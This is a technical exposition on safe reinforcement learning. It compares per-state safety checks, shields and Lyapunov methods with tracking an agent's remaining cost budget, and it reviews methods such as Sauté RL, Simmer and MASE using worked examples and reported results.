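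Control engineers often use a control barrier function to compute a machine's permitted inputs from its physical state. *History-Aware Control Barrier Functionals with Nonsingular Fading-Memory Kernels* (2026) treats protection rules that should permit different inputs in the same physical state, depending on how the machine got there. A function of the state alone cannot implement such rules, because it always permits the same inputs in the same state.

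Replacing a yes-or-no check with a graded score does not solve the problem. The theorem of Milosevic and colleagues covers any function that gives a state and action a number between 0 and 1, and their own training method uses one. A step of cost $c$ multiplies the credit for present and future rewards by $e^{-\lambda c}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strictness. Over an episode these factors multiply to $e^{-\lambda C}$, where $C$ is the total cost. But limiting the average of this product does not limit the average cost. With $\lambda = 1$, a policy that incurs a cost of 10 in half of its episodes and nothing in the rest has an average product of about 0.5. If the cost in those episodes is 1,000 instead, the average product is still about 0.5, but the average cost rises from 5 to 500.

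### Counting the ten-step episodes

The test bench shows how much a per-state check gives up. An episode is a sequence of ten choices between probing and holding, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ of them. The safe ones contain at most three probes:

$$\binom{10}{0} + \binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{2} + \binom{10}{3} = 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176.$$

With only one state, a per-state check must either always allow probing or never allow it. If it always allows probing, it admits all 1,024 episodes, 848 of which crack the part. If it never does, the only episode left is ten holds in a row.

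A designer might add the step number to the state, so that the check can give a different answer at each of the ten steps. A check that allows probing at $k$ of the steps admits $2^k$ episodes. With $k = 3$, all 8 episodes are safe, but with $k = 4$, one of the 16 has four probes and is harmful. A safe check of this kind therefore admits at most 8 episodes.

| Rule for probing | Episodes admitted | Harmful episodes admitted |
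|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 1,024 | 848 |
| Allow at four fixed steps | 16 | 1 |
| Allow at three fixed steps | 8 | 0 |
| Never allow | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly the safe episodes | 176 | 0 |

There are 120 ways to choose the three steps, and each of the 176 safe episodes is allowed by at least one of them. But the designer has to pick one set of steps before the episode starts. If the check allows probing only at steps one to three and the agent notices something interesting at step seven, it cannot probe then, even if it has not probed at all.

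These counts concern a limit that every episode must meet. A memoryless policy can more easily meet a limit on the average. An agent that probes with probability 0.3 at each step makes three probes on average, so it meets an average budget of 3, even though it cracks the part in about 35% of episodes. Castellano and colleagues cite Altman's book for the general result that, under a limit on the average total, memoryless policies can match the expected return of any policy with memory. This result does not carry over to a limit that every episode must meet.

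A check is harder to get right than a policy, however, because it must work for whatever policy the agent uses. This causes problems even with an average limit.

### Two rooms and one budget

Suppose an agent passes through room A and then room B. In each room it can take a free action or a risky action that costs 1, and the budget for the episode is 1. Three of the four possible plans are safe. The fourth takes the risky action in both rooms and costs 2, which exceeds the budget.

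A per-state check applies to each room separately, so it allows every combination of the actions it permits. If it permits the risky action in both rooms, it also allows the harmful fourth plan. To exclude that plan, it must forbid the risky action in one room, which leaves only two of the three safe plans.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), Heck, Macák and colleagues prove a general version of this for shields, which are programs that block or replace an agent's unsafe actions. If a shield allows several policies, it also allows any policy assembled from pieces of them. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015) likewise points out that a choice in one state can rule out choices in others, and suggests listing the smallest sets of conflicting choices and excluding each set as a whole. The two rooms have one such conflict. The test bench, with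 step numbers in its state, has 210, one for every group of four steps. Such a list relates choices in different states, so it is no longer a per-state check.

Now let the agent randomise, taking the risky action with probability $p$ in room A and $q$ in room B. Its average cost is $p + q$, so it meets an average budget of 1 when

$$p + q \le 1.$$

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that a policy takes the risky action in rooms A and B. The policy is safe if its average cost, $p + q$, is at most 1, so the safe policies form a triangle of area $\tfrac12$ in the unit square. A per-state check caps $p$ and $q$ separately, so the policies it allows form a rectangle. If it caps $p$ at $a$, it must cap $q$ at $1 - a$ or lower, because the agent may reach both caps. The rectangle's area is then at most $a(1-a)$, which peaks at $\tfrac14$ when $a = \tfrac12$. The best per-state check therefore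 allows half of the safe policies, by area. It rejects, for instance, a policy that takes the risky action 90% of the time in room A and never in room B, although that policy's average cost is only 0.9.

The largest box inside the safe region covers a rapidly shrinking share of it as the number of rooms grows. With $n$ rooms and a budget of 1, the safe region has volume $1/n!$ and the box has volume $1/n^n$, so the box covers 22% of the safe region for three rooms and about 0.04% for ten.

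Volume is a crude measure because it doesn't reflect how much reward the agent loses. Suppose the risky action earns 10 in room A and 1 in room B, and the free action earns nothing. The best safe policy always takes the risk in room A and earns 10. With both ceilings at $\tfrac12$, the agent earns at most 5.5. A designer who knew the rewards could set the ceilings at 1 and 0, and the agent would lose nothing, even though this rectangle has no area. If the agent is still learning the rewards, the designer may have to set the ceilings before anyone knows which room is worth the risk.

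### Dividing the budget in advance

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general method for limits on the average. They think it often more natural to define safety over a whole episode than over single states and actions, but they enforce it with a condition on each state. Their tool is a Lyapunov function $L$, a term from control theory. Here $L(s)$ is an allowance for the cost still to come from state $s$. The allowance at the start must not exceed the budget. In every state, the average cost of the next step plus the average allowance of the next state must not exceed the present allowance:

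$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c(s,a) + L(s')\right] \le L(s).$$

Any policy that meets this condition in every state has an average total within the budget. If the allowance is 1 in room A and $b$ in room B, the condition becomes $p \le 1 - b$ and $q \le b$, which define one of the rectangles.

The designer still has to choose $b$. Chow and colleagues prove that there is always a Lyapunov function whose permitted set contains an optimal policy, but it is generally unclear how to construct it without knowing that policy. Their own construction works if the known baseline policy is close enough to an optimal one, a condition they say is hard to verify. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) also warns that the permitted set does not usually contain the optimal policy.

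A simpler version gives every state the same extra allowance, equal to the spare budget divided by the expected length of an episode. If the baseline policy on the test bench always holds, it leaves the whole budget of 3 unused over ten steps, so the allowance is 0.3 and the agent may probe with a probability of up to 0.3 at any step. This check rejects a policy that probes three times at the start and then stops, although that policy never cracks a part. According to *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020), practical versions of the Lyapunov method for large problems use such a constant, which depends only on the starting state and the horizon.

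### Rooms on different branches

When the agent visits the rooms in turn, a check in room B could in principle look up what the agent did in room A. Heck and colleagues describe a case in which even a complete record would not help. Chance sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with probability one half, and a risky action in either room leads to a bad state. The probability of reaching a bad state must be at most 0.5. If the agent takes the risky action with probability $p$ in one room and $q$ in the other, its total risk is $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q$, so the limit is again $p + q \le 1$.

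Each episode now visits only one room, so its record contains nothing about what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield blocks the risky action in the first room, it interferes with a safe agent that takes the risk only in that room. If it allows the action, it must block the risky action in the second room, which interferes with a safe agent that takes the risk only in the second room. Heck and colleagues prove that for every tolerance strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state problem in which no shield can make all agents safe without ever interfering with a safe one. Their proof covers shields that use the whole history.

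Memory still helped in many of their experiments, which compared shields that kept the probability of a bad state within a limit. The shields included a strict one that allowed only the safest actions, one that used only the current state, and one that used the full history. They built the last two from the agent's logged choices. The table gives the share of a reward-seeking or random agent's choices that each shield allowed.

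| Problem and agent | Risk limit | Strict | Current state only | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit, reward-seeking | 0.1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 20.2% |
| Delivery drone, reward-seeking | 0.2 | 20.7% | 23.9% | 65.6% |
| Larger drone task, reward-seeking | 0.2 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 74.3% |
| Battery management, reward-seeking | 0.2 | 77.1% | 92.4% | 90.8% |
| Battery management, random | 0.2 | 79.8% | 100% | 84.1% |

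In the corridor and drone tasks, the shield without memory allowed little more than the strict one. It did better on battery management, probably because a decision about one state applies to every history that reaches it, so the shield needs fewer logged examples. The advantage of memory depends on having enough data.

### When the current state is enough

A per-state check is exact if the state determines the running total. Suppose a trader starts every episode with €1,000, cannot borrow or add money, and fails if the balance drops below €900. A balance of €930 means a net loss of €70, whatever trades came before, so the check can forbid any trade that could lose more than €30. It would also have to forbid trades that make a later drop below €900 unavoidable. The starting sum has to be fixed or recorded in the state. If the limit is a loss of €100 and some episodes start with €1,050, a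 trader with €950 can lose another €50 if the episode started with €1,000, but nothing more if it started with €1,050.

A per-state check is also exact if harm occurs only in error states and the designer tolerates no risk of reaching one. Researchers in formal verification treat this as a safety game, which the agent wins by staying within a set of safe states whatever its environment does. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites the classical result that the most permissive winning rule, if one exists, is unique and depends only on the current state. A computer can find this rule in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. It first computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid harm forever. The rule then permits exactly those actions that cannot lead out of the region.

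The past does not matter here because there is no partial damage. An agent inside the region is as safe as if it had just started, and any action that might lead outside is unacceptable whatever came before. The agent can also combine permitted actions in any way without leaving the region, so the two-room problem does not arise. Castellano and colleagues note that the result also applies to totals when the budget is zero. For example, "never allow" would be the right rule if the first probe cracked the part.

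Once the designer tolerates some risk, having error states no longer guarantees that a check on the current state is exact. Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages and a 20% limit on the risk of disaster over the whole episode. In each of the first two stages, the agent can take a risky action with a 10% chance of disaster or a safe action with none. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking one risky action gives a total risk of $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, which is acceptable, but taking two gives $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$, which exceeds the limit.

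Suppose a per-state check uses a probability of the kind that Geibel and Wysotzki define, and tests whether the agent can still keep the risk at or below 20%. The risky action passes at the first stage because the agent could be careful afterwards and stay at 19%. It passes again at the second stage because the risk from there on is also 19%, which excludes the 10% risk that the agent has already survived. In the battery task, a shield that compared each action's risk with the lowest available risk did not restrict the reward-seeking agent at all. The agent's probability of reaching a bad state stayed at 47.9%, even when the limit was 1%.

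Some limits do apply to single steps. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) explains that a low cost at one step can offset a high cost at another under a limit on the total, but not under a step-wise limit. Milosevic and colleagues treat fuel and total exposure as budgets. In their simulations of human walking, however, too much joint torque is a sign that the gait is deteriorating now, and a gentle next step doesn't make it acceptable to exceed the limit later. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) similarly keeps the remaining budget in the state for hard resource limits, but treats collisions, unsafe temperatures and dangerously low blood sugar as limits on the state.

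### A cap on every step

A designer who cannot change the state can still make a per-state check safe by capping the cost of each step. If an episode has at most $T$ steps and each step's cost is at most $d/T$, the total cannot exceed the budget $d$. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, because every policy that meets the per-step limit also meets the budget, but not the other way round.

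On the test bench the cap is $3/10 = 0.3$. A probe costs 1, so the cap blocks every probe and admits only one of the 176 safe episodes. If the agent could make lighter probes of any size, the cap would allow ten probes of cost 0.3 each but still forbid a single probe of cost 1. The cap can differ between steps, because any list of caps that adds up to the budget is safe. For example, the rule that allows probing at three fixed steps has caps of 1 at those steps and 0 elsewhere.

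With a discounted total, a cap can work even for episodes with no fixed end. If no step costs more than $\xi$, the total is at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \xi = \frac{\xi}{1-\gamma},$$

which is within the budget if $\xi \le (1-\gamma)d$. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDPO*, prove this containment for a slightly different limit, on the average over episodes of the largest single cost. The cost at any one step is at most the largest cost in the episode, so the same sum applies. If the step limit is higher than $(1-\gamma)d$, a policy that meets it may break the budget, and in general neither set of policies contains the other.

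Their experiments, in which a simulated robot hand learned to handle objects, are in this second situation. The discount factor was 0.998 and the budget was 35, so the step limit would have had to be at most $0.002 \times 35 = 0.07$. They set it to 1, which is about 14 times as high and alone would allow a discounted total of up to 500. They therefore needed both limits, and they trained with both.

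The discounted cap can be too loose when harm does not fade with time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a budget of 3, the cap is 0.3. A machine that wears by 0.3 per step for 100 steps has a discounted total just under 3, but its actual wear is 30. To keep total wear within the budget, the designer needs the cap $d/T$, which here is $3/100 = 0.03$.

### Making the state rich enough

The first problem, that episodes with different pasts can reach the same state, can always be solved by defining the state as the complete history of the episode. The same-state argument therefore rules out only checks on states that lack the information needed to tell safe totals from harmful ones.

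The Markov property does not ensure that a check on the current state can tell safe episodes from harmful ones, as the single-state test bench shows. Choosing state variables by how well they predict the reward, as in the business simulator, does not ensure it either. A designer has to find out directly whether the agent can reach the same state by both a low-cost and a high-cost route, and whether a possible next action would be safe only after the low-cost route.

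A check usually needs far less than the complete history. Before the tenth step of the test bench there are 512 possible histories, but the check depends only on whether the agent has made fewer than three probes. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) gives the general result that the most permissive strategies in safety games need either no memory or a finite amount. If every episode must meet the limit, a record of the remaining budget is enough. If the limit applies to an average or a probability, Heck and colleagues' example of rooms on different branches remains a problem even when the check uses the whole history.

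Wachi and colleagues prove that a limit on the total cost of an episode is equivalent to a limit on the cost of each step. This is consistent with the argument above because their step limit is the remaining budget, which depends on the costs the agent has already incurred. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a shield with one fixed threshold can enforce a local condition but does not express the budget for the episode.

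A function of the current state and action can still give the budget that an action requires. Castellano and colleagues define $k_*(s,a)$ as the smallest budget that the agent can be certain not to exceed if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. On the test bench this is 1 for a probe and 0 for a hold. An action that does no damage itself, but leads to a state where the agent cannot avoid two units of damage, has $k_* = 2$. The past does not affect this number, which counts only future damage, but whether the agent may take the action depends on how much of the budget is left.

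## Does tracking the remaining budget repair the check?

Tracking the remaining budget repairs the check for a limit that every episode must meet, as long as no cost is negative and the check looks far enough ahead. The agent needs to know only how much budget is left, not how it was spent, just as someone with €50 to last the week can decide on the next purchase without a list of past ones.

### The next cost has to fit

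Let $b_t$ be the remaining budget just before step $t$:

$$b_t = d - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} c(s_k, a_k), \qquad b_0 = d.$$

If costs are never negative, the total cost of an episode is at most $d$ exactly when, at every step,

$$c(s_t, a_t) \le b_t.$$

To see why, we can move the earlier costs to the left-hand side, so that the condition at step $t$ requires the costs up to and including step $t$ to sum to at most $d$. If this holds at every step, it holds at the last one, where the sum is the episode's total. Conversely, if the total is at most $d$, the condition holds at every step, because the costs are non-negative and so no earlier sum can exceed the total.

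The agent can update the remaining budget without storing its past costs, because $b_{t+1} = b_t - c(s_t, a_t)$ depends only on the current budget, state and action. The pair $(s_t, b_t)$ therefore has the Markov property, so a check that receives this pair can again use only the current augmented state.

In their survey, Wachi and colleagues give a version for discounted totals. They rescale the remaining budget at each step so that the agent can compare it directly with the next cost:

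$$\eta_t = \gamma^{-t}\left(d - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k c(s_k, a_k)\right), \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma}, \qquad \eta_0 = d.$$

The equivalence then becomes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma^k c(s_k, a_k) \le d \iff c(s_t, a_t) \le \eta_t.$$

The sum on the left has to include step $t$. In the lemma as Wachi and colleagues print it, the sum stops at $t-1$, which makes the lemma false. After three probes on the test bench, the costs add up to 3, which is the whole budget but still within it, and a fourth probe would add 1 and exceed it. Their proof sums over the whole episode and is sound. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) had already given the correct sum.

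Dividing by $\gamma$ makes an unspent budget grow. If the test bench used a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that held for the first five steps would have about 5.08 units left instead of 3. It could then probe at all five remaining steps and crack the part, while its discounted total of 2.42 stayed within the budget of 3. The test bench therefore needs $\gamma = 1$, as does any problem where harm doesn't fade with time.

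### Exactly the safe episodes

On the test bench, the check allows a probe whenever at least one unit of budget remains. Each probe uses one unit, so the check allows the first three and blocks the fourth, regardless of when they occur. It therefore admits exactly the 176 episodes with at most three probes.

One can also count them step by step. Let $N(n, b)$ be the number of ways to fill the last $n$ steps with $b$ units left. The agent either holds or probes, so

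$$N(n, b) = N(n-1, b) + N(n-1, b-1), \qquad N(n, 0) = N(0, b) = 1.$$

This gives $N(10, 3) = N(9, 3) + N(9, 2) = 130 + 46 = 176$. If the agent holds at step one, 130 safe episodes are still possible, and if it probes, 46 are.

The best safe check based only on the step number allowed 8 episodes, and its three probing steps had to be fixed in advance. If the state includes the remaining budget, an agent that notices something interesting at step seven can probe then, as long as it has a unit left. The check needs only the remaining budget, which has four possible values, not the step number.

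### Is a limit on the total a limit on each step?

Wachi and colleagues conclude from their lemma that problems with a cumulative constraint "can be transformed" into problems with a limit on each step. By their definition, one kind of problem can be transformed into another if, for every limit of the first kind, there is a limit of the second kind that exactly the same policies meet. When the cumulative limit must hold in every episode, their limit on each step is a list of thresholds, one number $\xi_t$ for each time step, and the cost of step $t$ must never exceed $\xi_t$.

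Their proof sets the threshold $\xi_t = \eta_t$, but $\eta_t$ depends on the history, not only on the time step. Before the fourth step of a test-bench episode, $\eta_t$ is 3 if the agent has held three times and 0 if it has probed three times.

The problem with two rooms and a budget of 1 is a counterexample to the claim when thresholds are fixed in advance. The thresholds in both rooms must be at least 1 to admit both safe plans that take a single risk, but then the plan that takes both risks also passes.

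*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent learns each threshold only when it reaches that step. The threshold can then depend on the costs so far, and the claim is correct for limits on every episode. However, someone must still track those costs to set the threshold, even though the check itself no longer needs the history.

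For limits on the average, the survey uses $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t, a_t)] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_t]$ as the step-wise limit, so the threshold depends on the policy itself. For example, if an agent takes the risky action with probability $p$ in room A and $q$ in room B, the threshold for $q$ is $1 - p$.

If thresholds may depend on the policy, calling a limit "transformed" means little, because any limit then has a step-wise version. Every policy that meets the limit gets a threshold that no cost exceeds, and every other policy gets one that it is bound to exceed. The history-dependent threshold is more useful because the agent can compute it from costs it has observed, whereas computing the policy-dependent one would require the average over many episodes.

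The problems that the 2023 paper transforms include limits on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, even though these are limits on an expected total cost, which the paper places outside its scope. In Heck and colleagues' example with rooms on different branches, the agent enters either room with its full budget, so the remaining budget can't distinguish a policy that takes the risk in one room from one that takes it in both.

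Tracking the actual remaining budget is still safe when only the average matters, but it is stricter than necessary. In the two-room problem, a policy with $p = q = 0.5$ has an average cost of 1, which is allowed. It would take both risks in a quarter of its episodes, and the check would stop it each time.

### Sauté RL: a penalty for overspending

Sauté RL (the name comes from "safety augmented") turns this account into a learning method. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the agent's state, with the same recurrence as $\eta_t$ and a starting value of $d$. They then change the reward. As long as $z_t \ge 0$, the agent receives its ordinary reward, and once the budget is overspent, it receives a penalty $-n$ at every step instead:

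$$\tilde r(s_t, z_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} r(s_t, a_t) & \text{if } z_t \ge 0, \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

The result is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without a separate limit, so any standard algorithm can work on it. In practice, the method is a wrapper around the simulator. Under mild conditions, such as bounded rewards and a closed and bounded action set, Sootla and colleagues prove that some optimal policy depends only on $s$ and $z$. They also show that the values of these problems approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows. If the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with a finite value, that policy is also the best one that stays within the budget with probability 1.

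One experiment compared Sauté RL with other methods on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal beyond a hazardous area. Each step in the hazard used 1 unit of a budget of 20. All the methods built on TRPO, a standard algorithm that improves its policy in small updates. The figures come from episodes collected during training.

| Method | What it limits | Task score | Average cost | Cost at the 90th percentile | Cost at the 99th percentile |
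|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | nothing | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
| CPO | average total | 2.93 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | average total | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| PID-Lagrangian | average total | 2.90 | 18.2 | 52 | 60 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | average of the worst episodes | 2.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Sauté TRPO | total of every episode | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The three methods that limit the average cost kept it below 20, as designed, but one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more. Sauté RL had zero cost in at least 99% of its episodes, though its score was slightly lower. Its average cost of 0.19 must therefore come from at most 1% of episodes, whose costs averaged about 19 or more. Sootla and colleagues report a few episodes over the budget in this kind of task. A similar experiment with a car-like robot gave nearly the same pattern.

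Sauté RL mostly avoided the hazard here and left its budget unused. It used more of it on a double pendulum, where its average cost was about 38 against a budget of 40. In that task, the methods that limit average cost produced policies with low costs from some starting positions and high costs from others.

In a double pendulum task, when Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty, the agent no longer used its whole budget and did worse at the task. On a single pendulum, removing it hardly mattered. Every episode there started near the same position, so the remaining budget at any given time was nearly the same in every episode. An experiment on a task like that could easily wrongly suggest that the budget isn't needed.

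Because the budget is the starting value of a state variable, one policy can work with several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although a few episodes exceeded the budget. Drawing the starting budget at random between 5 and 100 during training improved compliance.

The penalty $n$ is finite in practice, and a larger one isn't always better. On the double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

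With a finite penalty, an agent may accept a small chance of overspending, particularly near the end of an episode, when few penalised steps remain. Suppose the penalty is 200 per step, one step will follow, and an action earns 1 more than the alternative but overspends one time in a thousand. The expected penalty is about 0.2, which is less than the extra 1, so the agent takes the risk.

In the formula, the penalty depends on the budget before the action, so the penalty for overspending comes one step later. This is fine in the endless episodes that the theory covers. In a ten-step episode, the designer has to test the budget after the action, or a fourth probe at step ten would bring no penalty.

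Sootla and colleagues also acknowledge that Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. The agent learns to respect the budget from penalties it receives only when it overspends.

### Simmer: start with a smaller budget

In a second paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce these early violations. They had noticed that a smaller budget led to smaller bursts of cost at the start of training. Their method, Simmer, therefore begins with a strict budget and raises it in stages to the real one. The augmented state is the same as in Sauté RL, and only its starting value changes between rounds of training.

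One version sets the budget with a PI controller, which reacts to the current error and to the sum of past errors. The controller raises the budget slightly when recent episodes incur less cost than the schedule allows and lowers it when they incur more. In the other version, a small learning agent moves the budget up or down a list of levels. After an unsafe round, for example, the agent gets a reward of 2 for lowering the budget and −1 for anything else.

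On a pendulum task where every episode had to stay within the budget, both versions had an initial burst of violations, after which fewer episodes exceeded the budget. Sootla and colleagues say some initial burst is inevitable for an agent that starts without a model of its environment.

They also ran Simmer on six robot tasks with a limit on the average cost, raising the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Over all of training, Simmer incurred 1.4 to 1.8 units of cost per 100 steps, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for PID-Lagrangian, which used the final budget throughout. The two methods had similar final scores in most tasks. Simmer scored 24.0 to PID-Lagrangian's 27.5 in one task with the car-like robot, and did slightly better in two others.

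The schedule alone would produce an improvement of about this size. Episodes in these tasks last 1,000 steps, so a budget of 25 allows 2.5 units per 100 steps. A schedule with equal time at budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25 allows an average of 17.5 per episode, or 1.75 per 100 steps. Simmer's rate was between 1.77 and 1.83 in five of the six tasks. So the agent seems to have used roughly the full budget at each stage, and the gain came from the smaller budgets.

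The paper argues that the remaining budget is often crucial for average limits too. In its example, a robot has two safe paths through a hazard, and the paths cross in the middle. Each path is within the budget, but switching paths at the crossing exceeds it, so the robot needs to know which way it came. In the experiments, a standard algorithm with the remaining budget in its state almost never violated the average limit on the pendulum, while the same algorithm without it had trouble converging.

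The experiments are consistent with Altman's result that memoryless policies are good enough for an average limit, because that result concerns the best policy that exists rather than the one an algorithm finds. With the remaining budget in the state, the agent can see at every step how close it is to the limit. This probably makes learning easier even where a memoryless policy could do equally well.

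Simmer requires a task that is solvable at every budget on the schedule. If reaching a goal incurs a safety cost of at least 12 and the schedule starts at 10, the agent cannot reach the goal safely in the first stage, so it learns either to ignore the goal or to exceed the budget.

### MASE: stop before overspending

Both methods so far learn from penalties after the budget runs out. Wachi and colleagues (2023) aim to keep the agent from exceeding the budget during training as well. In their setting, the generalized safe exploration problem, the agent knows the current threshold $b_t$ at each step, which can be the remaining budget, but it doesn't know an action's cost in advance.

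Their algorithm, MASE, estimates the cost of each action as $\mu(s, a)$ together with a margin of error $\Gamma(s, a)$. The margin must be wide enough that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true costs of all states and actions lie within it. Costs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent may choose only actions with

$$\min\{1,\ \mu(s_t, a) + \Gamma(s_t, a)\} \le b_t.$$

Suppose 0.5 units of the budget remain and the agent estimates that an action will use 0.3, give or take 0.3. The action could use 0.6, so it is not allowed. Once more data has narrowed the margin to 0.1, the action could use at most 0.4, so it is allowed.

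If the agent reaches a state where no action passes, it makes an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns it to the starting state. The action that led there receives a penalty of $-c/\min_a \Gamma(s_{t+1}, a)$, where $c$ is now a fixed positive number. With $c = 1$, the penalty is −2 if the smallest margin is 0.5, and −20 if it is 0.05. The penalty is therefore mild while the agent is unsure whether the stop was necessary. MASE recalculates stored penalties as its estimates improve.

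Wachi and colleagues prove that the agent stays within its limits throughout training with probability at least $1 - \delta$. They also prove that the penalties don't change which policy is best, as long as the margins are small enough and $c$ is large enough.

Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on two Safety Gym tasks, with a point-shaped robot and a car-like one. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the budget was 20. MASE stayed within the budget in every episode, including during training. Sauté RL exceeded it in some episodes, and TRPO, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it repeatedly. But after training, MASE earned less reward than the other methods. The researchers suggest that its cautious estimates triggered too many stops, which kept the agent from exploring.

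The check may have contributed little to this result. If costs aren't discounted, every action passes while at least one unit of budget remains, because no cost can exceed 1. Once the budget is used up, an action passes only if the agent is certain that it has zero cost, and a statistical estimate can rarely establish that. So on these tasks MASE is close to a much simpler rule that ends the episode after twenty unsafe steps, though its penalty still teaches the agent to avoid reaching that point.

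MASE therefore depends on an emergency stop that is available in every state, always works and incurs no cost. That may be realistic for a robot on a factory floor with a person next to it, but a helicopter in flight or a patient's course of drugs can't be stopped and restarted. Wachi and colleagues mention that in hazardous places the agent would have to learn its own way back to the start, which they leave to future work.

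### More recent uses

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends state augmentation to tasks that never end, in which the agent maximises its average reward per step. A fixed total budget would not work for such tasks, because any steady cost would eventually exhaust it.

Other recent work still handles a total without tracking it. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deal with networks of drones that have both step-wise limits, such as a minimum distance between drones, and cumulative ones, such as energy use. They argue that the two need distinct treatment. For a cumulative limit, they spread the discounted budget $d$ evenly over time and subtract from the reward a penalty of

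$$\lambda\left(c(s_t, a_t) - (1 - \gamma)d\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is a price that rises when the average total is too high. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a budget of 10, each step has an allowance of 0.1. A step that costs 0.5 brings a penalty of $0.4\lambda$, and a free step brings a small bonus.

The method applies the same penalty to the next unit of energy whether a drone's battery is full or empty. This works for a limit on average use, which is what the method enforces. But Peng and colleagues list the energy budget of a drone swarm among the hard constraints, and a swarm can stay within its budget on average and still run out of power on some flights.

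### Losses that a later gain makes up

The proof of the budget rule relies on costs never being negative. Rewards can have either sign, so the proof does not hold if a designer applies the rule directly to the return to limit losses.

Suppose an episode gives a reward of −4 and then one of +5, and harm occurs only if the return is below −3. The return is +1, so the episode is harmless. A limit of −3 on the running sum blocks the first step, because that step brings the sum to −4. Expressed as a budget, the first step uses 4 when only 3 is available, and the second would restore 5.

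When rewards can be both positive and negative, only one half of the proof fails. The check still never lets a harmful episode through, because the last step must also pass and the sum at that step is the episode's total. But a harmless total no longer guarantees that the earlier sums stayed within the limit. The rule is therefore too strict, since it rules out any plan whose early losses exceed the limit, even if later gains would make up for them.

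Sometimes the designer does want the running limit. If a trader's account closes when its loss reaches €100, the trader can't make up the loss with the next trade. The harm then depends on the lowest point of the running total, not on the final return.

### A free corridor with a costly exit

The rule can also fail when every cost is non-negative. Suppose the agent has 1 unit of budget left at the entrance of a corridor. Walking in costs 0, but the only way out, at the far end, costs 2. The first step passes the check because 0 is less than 1, but the agent then can't leave the corridor without exceeding its budget.

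The lemma still holds here, so the total is within the budget exactly when every step passes, and the step through the exit does not pass. But the lemma doesn't guarantee that the agent always has an action that passes. This problem never arose on the test bench because the agent could always hold without using any of the budget.

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, make the same point about dangers at a single step, such as a fast car that is already too close to a wall to stop. They therefore require that, with high probability, all the remaining steps of the episode are safe, not just the next one. For this, their agent needs a known cautious policy, such as driving slowly at a constant speed, and a bound on how much further the state can move when the agent departs from that policy.

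For budgets, the repair is to count the unavoidable future cost in advance. Let $K(s)$ be the least cost-to-go from state $s$, meaning the smallest further cost that the agent can be sure not to exceed if it acts as cautiously as possible. It is 0 at the end of the episode, and one can compute it backwards:

$$K(s) = \min_a \left[ c(s, a) + \max_{s'} K(s') \right],$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that the action can lead to. (In an episode with a fixed number of steps, the state also has to include the step number.) The corrected rule is that the cost so far, plus the cost of this step, plus the least cost-to-go afterwards, must stay within the budget:

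$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} c(s_k, a_k) + c(s_t, a_t) + \max_{s'} K(s') \le d.$$

Inside the corridor, the minimum cost-to-go is 2. The rule blocks an agent at the entrance with only 1 unit of budget left from taking the first step, because it couldn't get out without exceeding its budget. An agent with 2 units may enter.

If the agent starts with a budget of at least $K(s_0)$, the corrected rule always allows at least one action. As long as the remaining budget covers $K(s_t)$, the most cautious action passes. After any action that passes, the remaining budget covers $K(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$, so some action passes at the next step too. At the end $K$ is 0, so the remaining budget is not negative and the total is within $d$. The rule blocks an action only if that action can lead to a state from which the agent can't guarantee staying within the budget.

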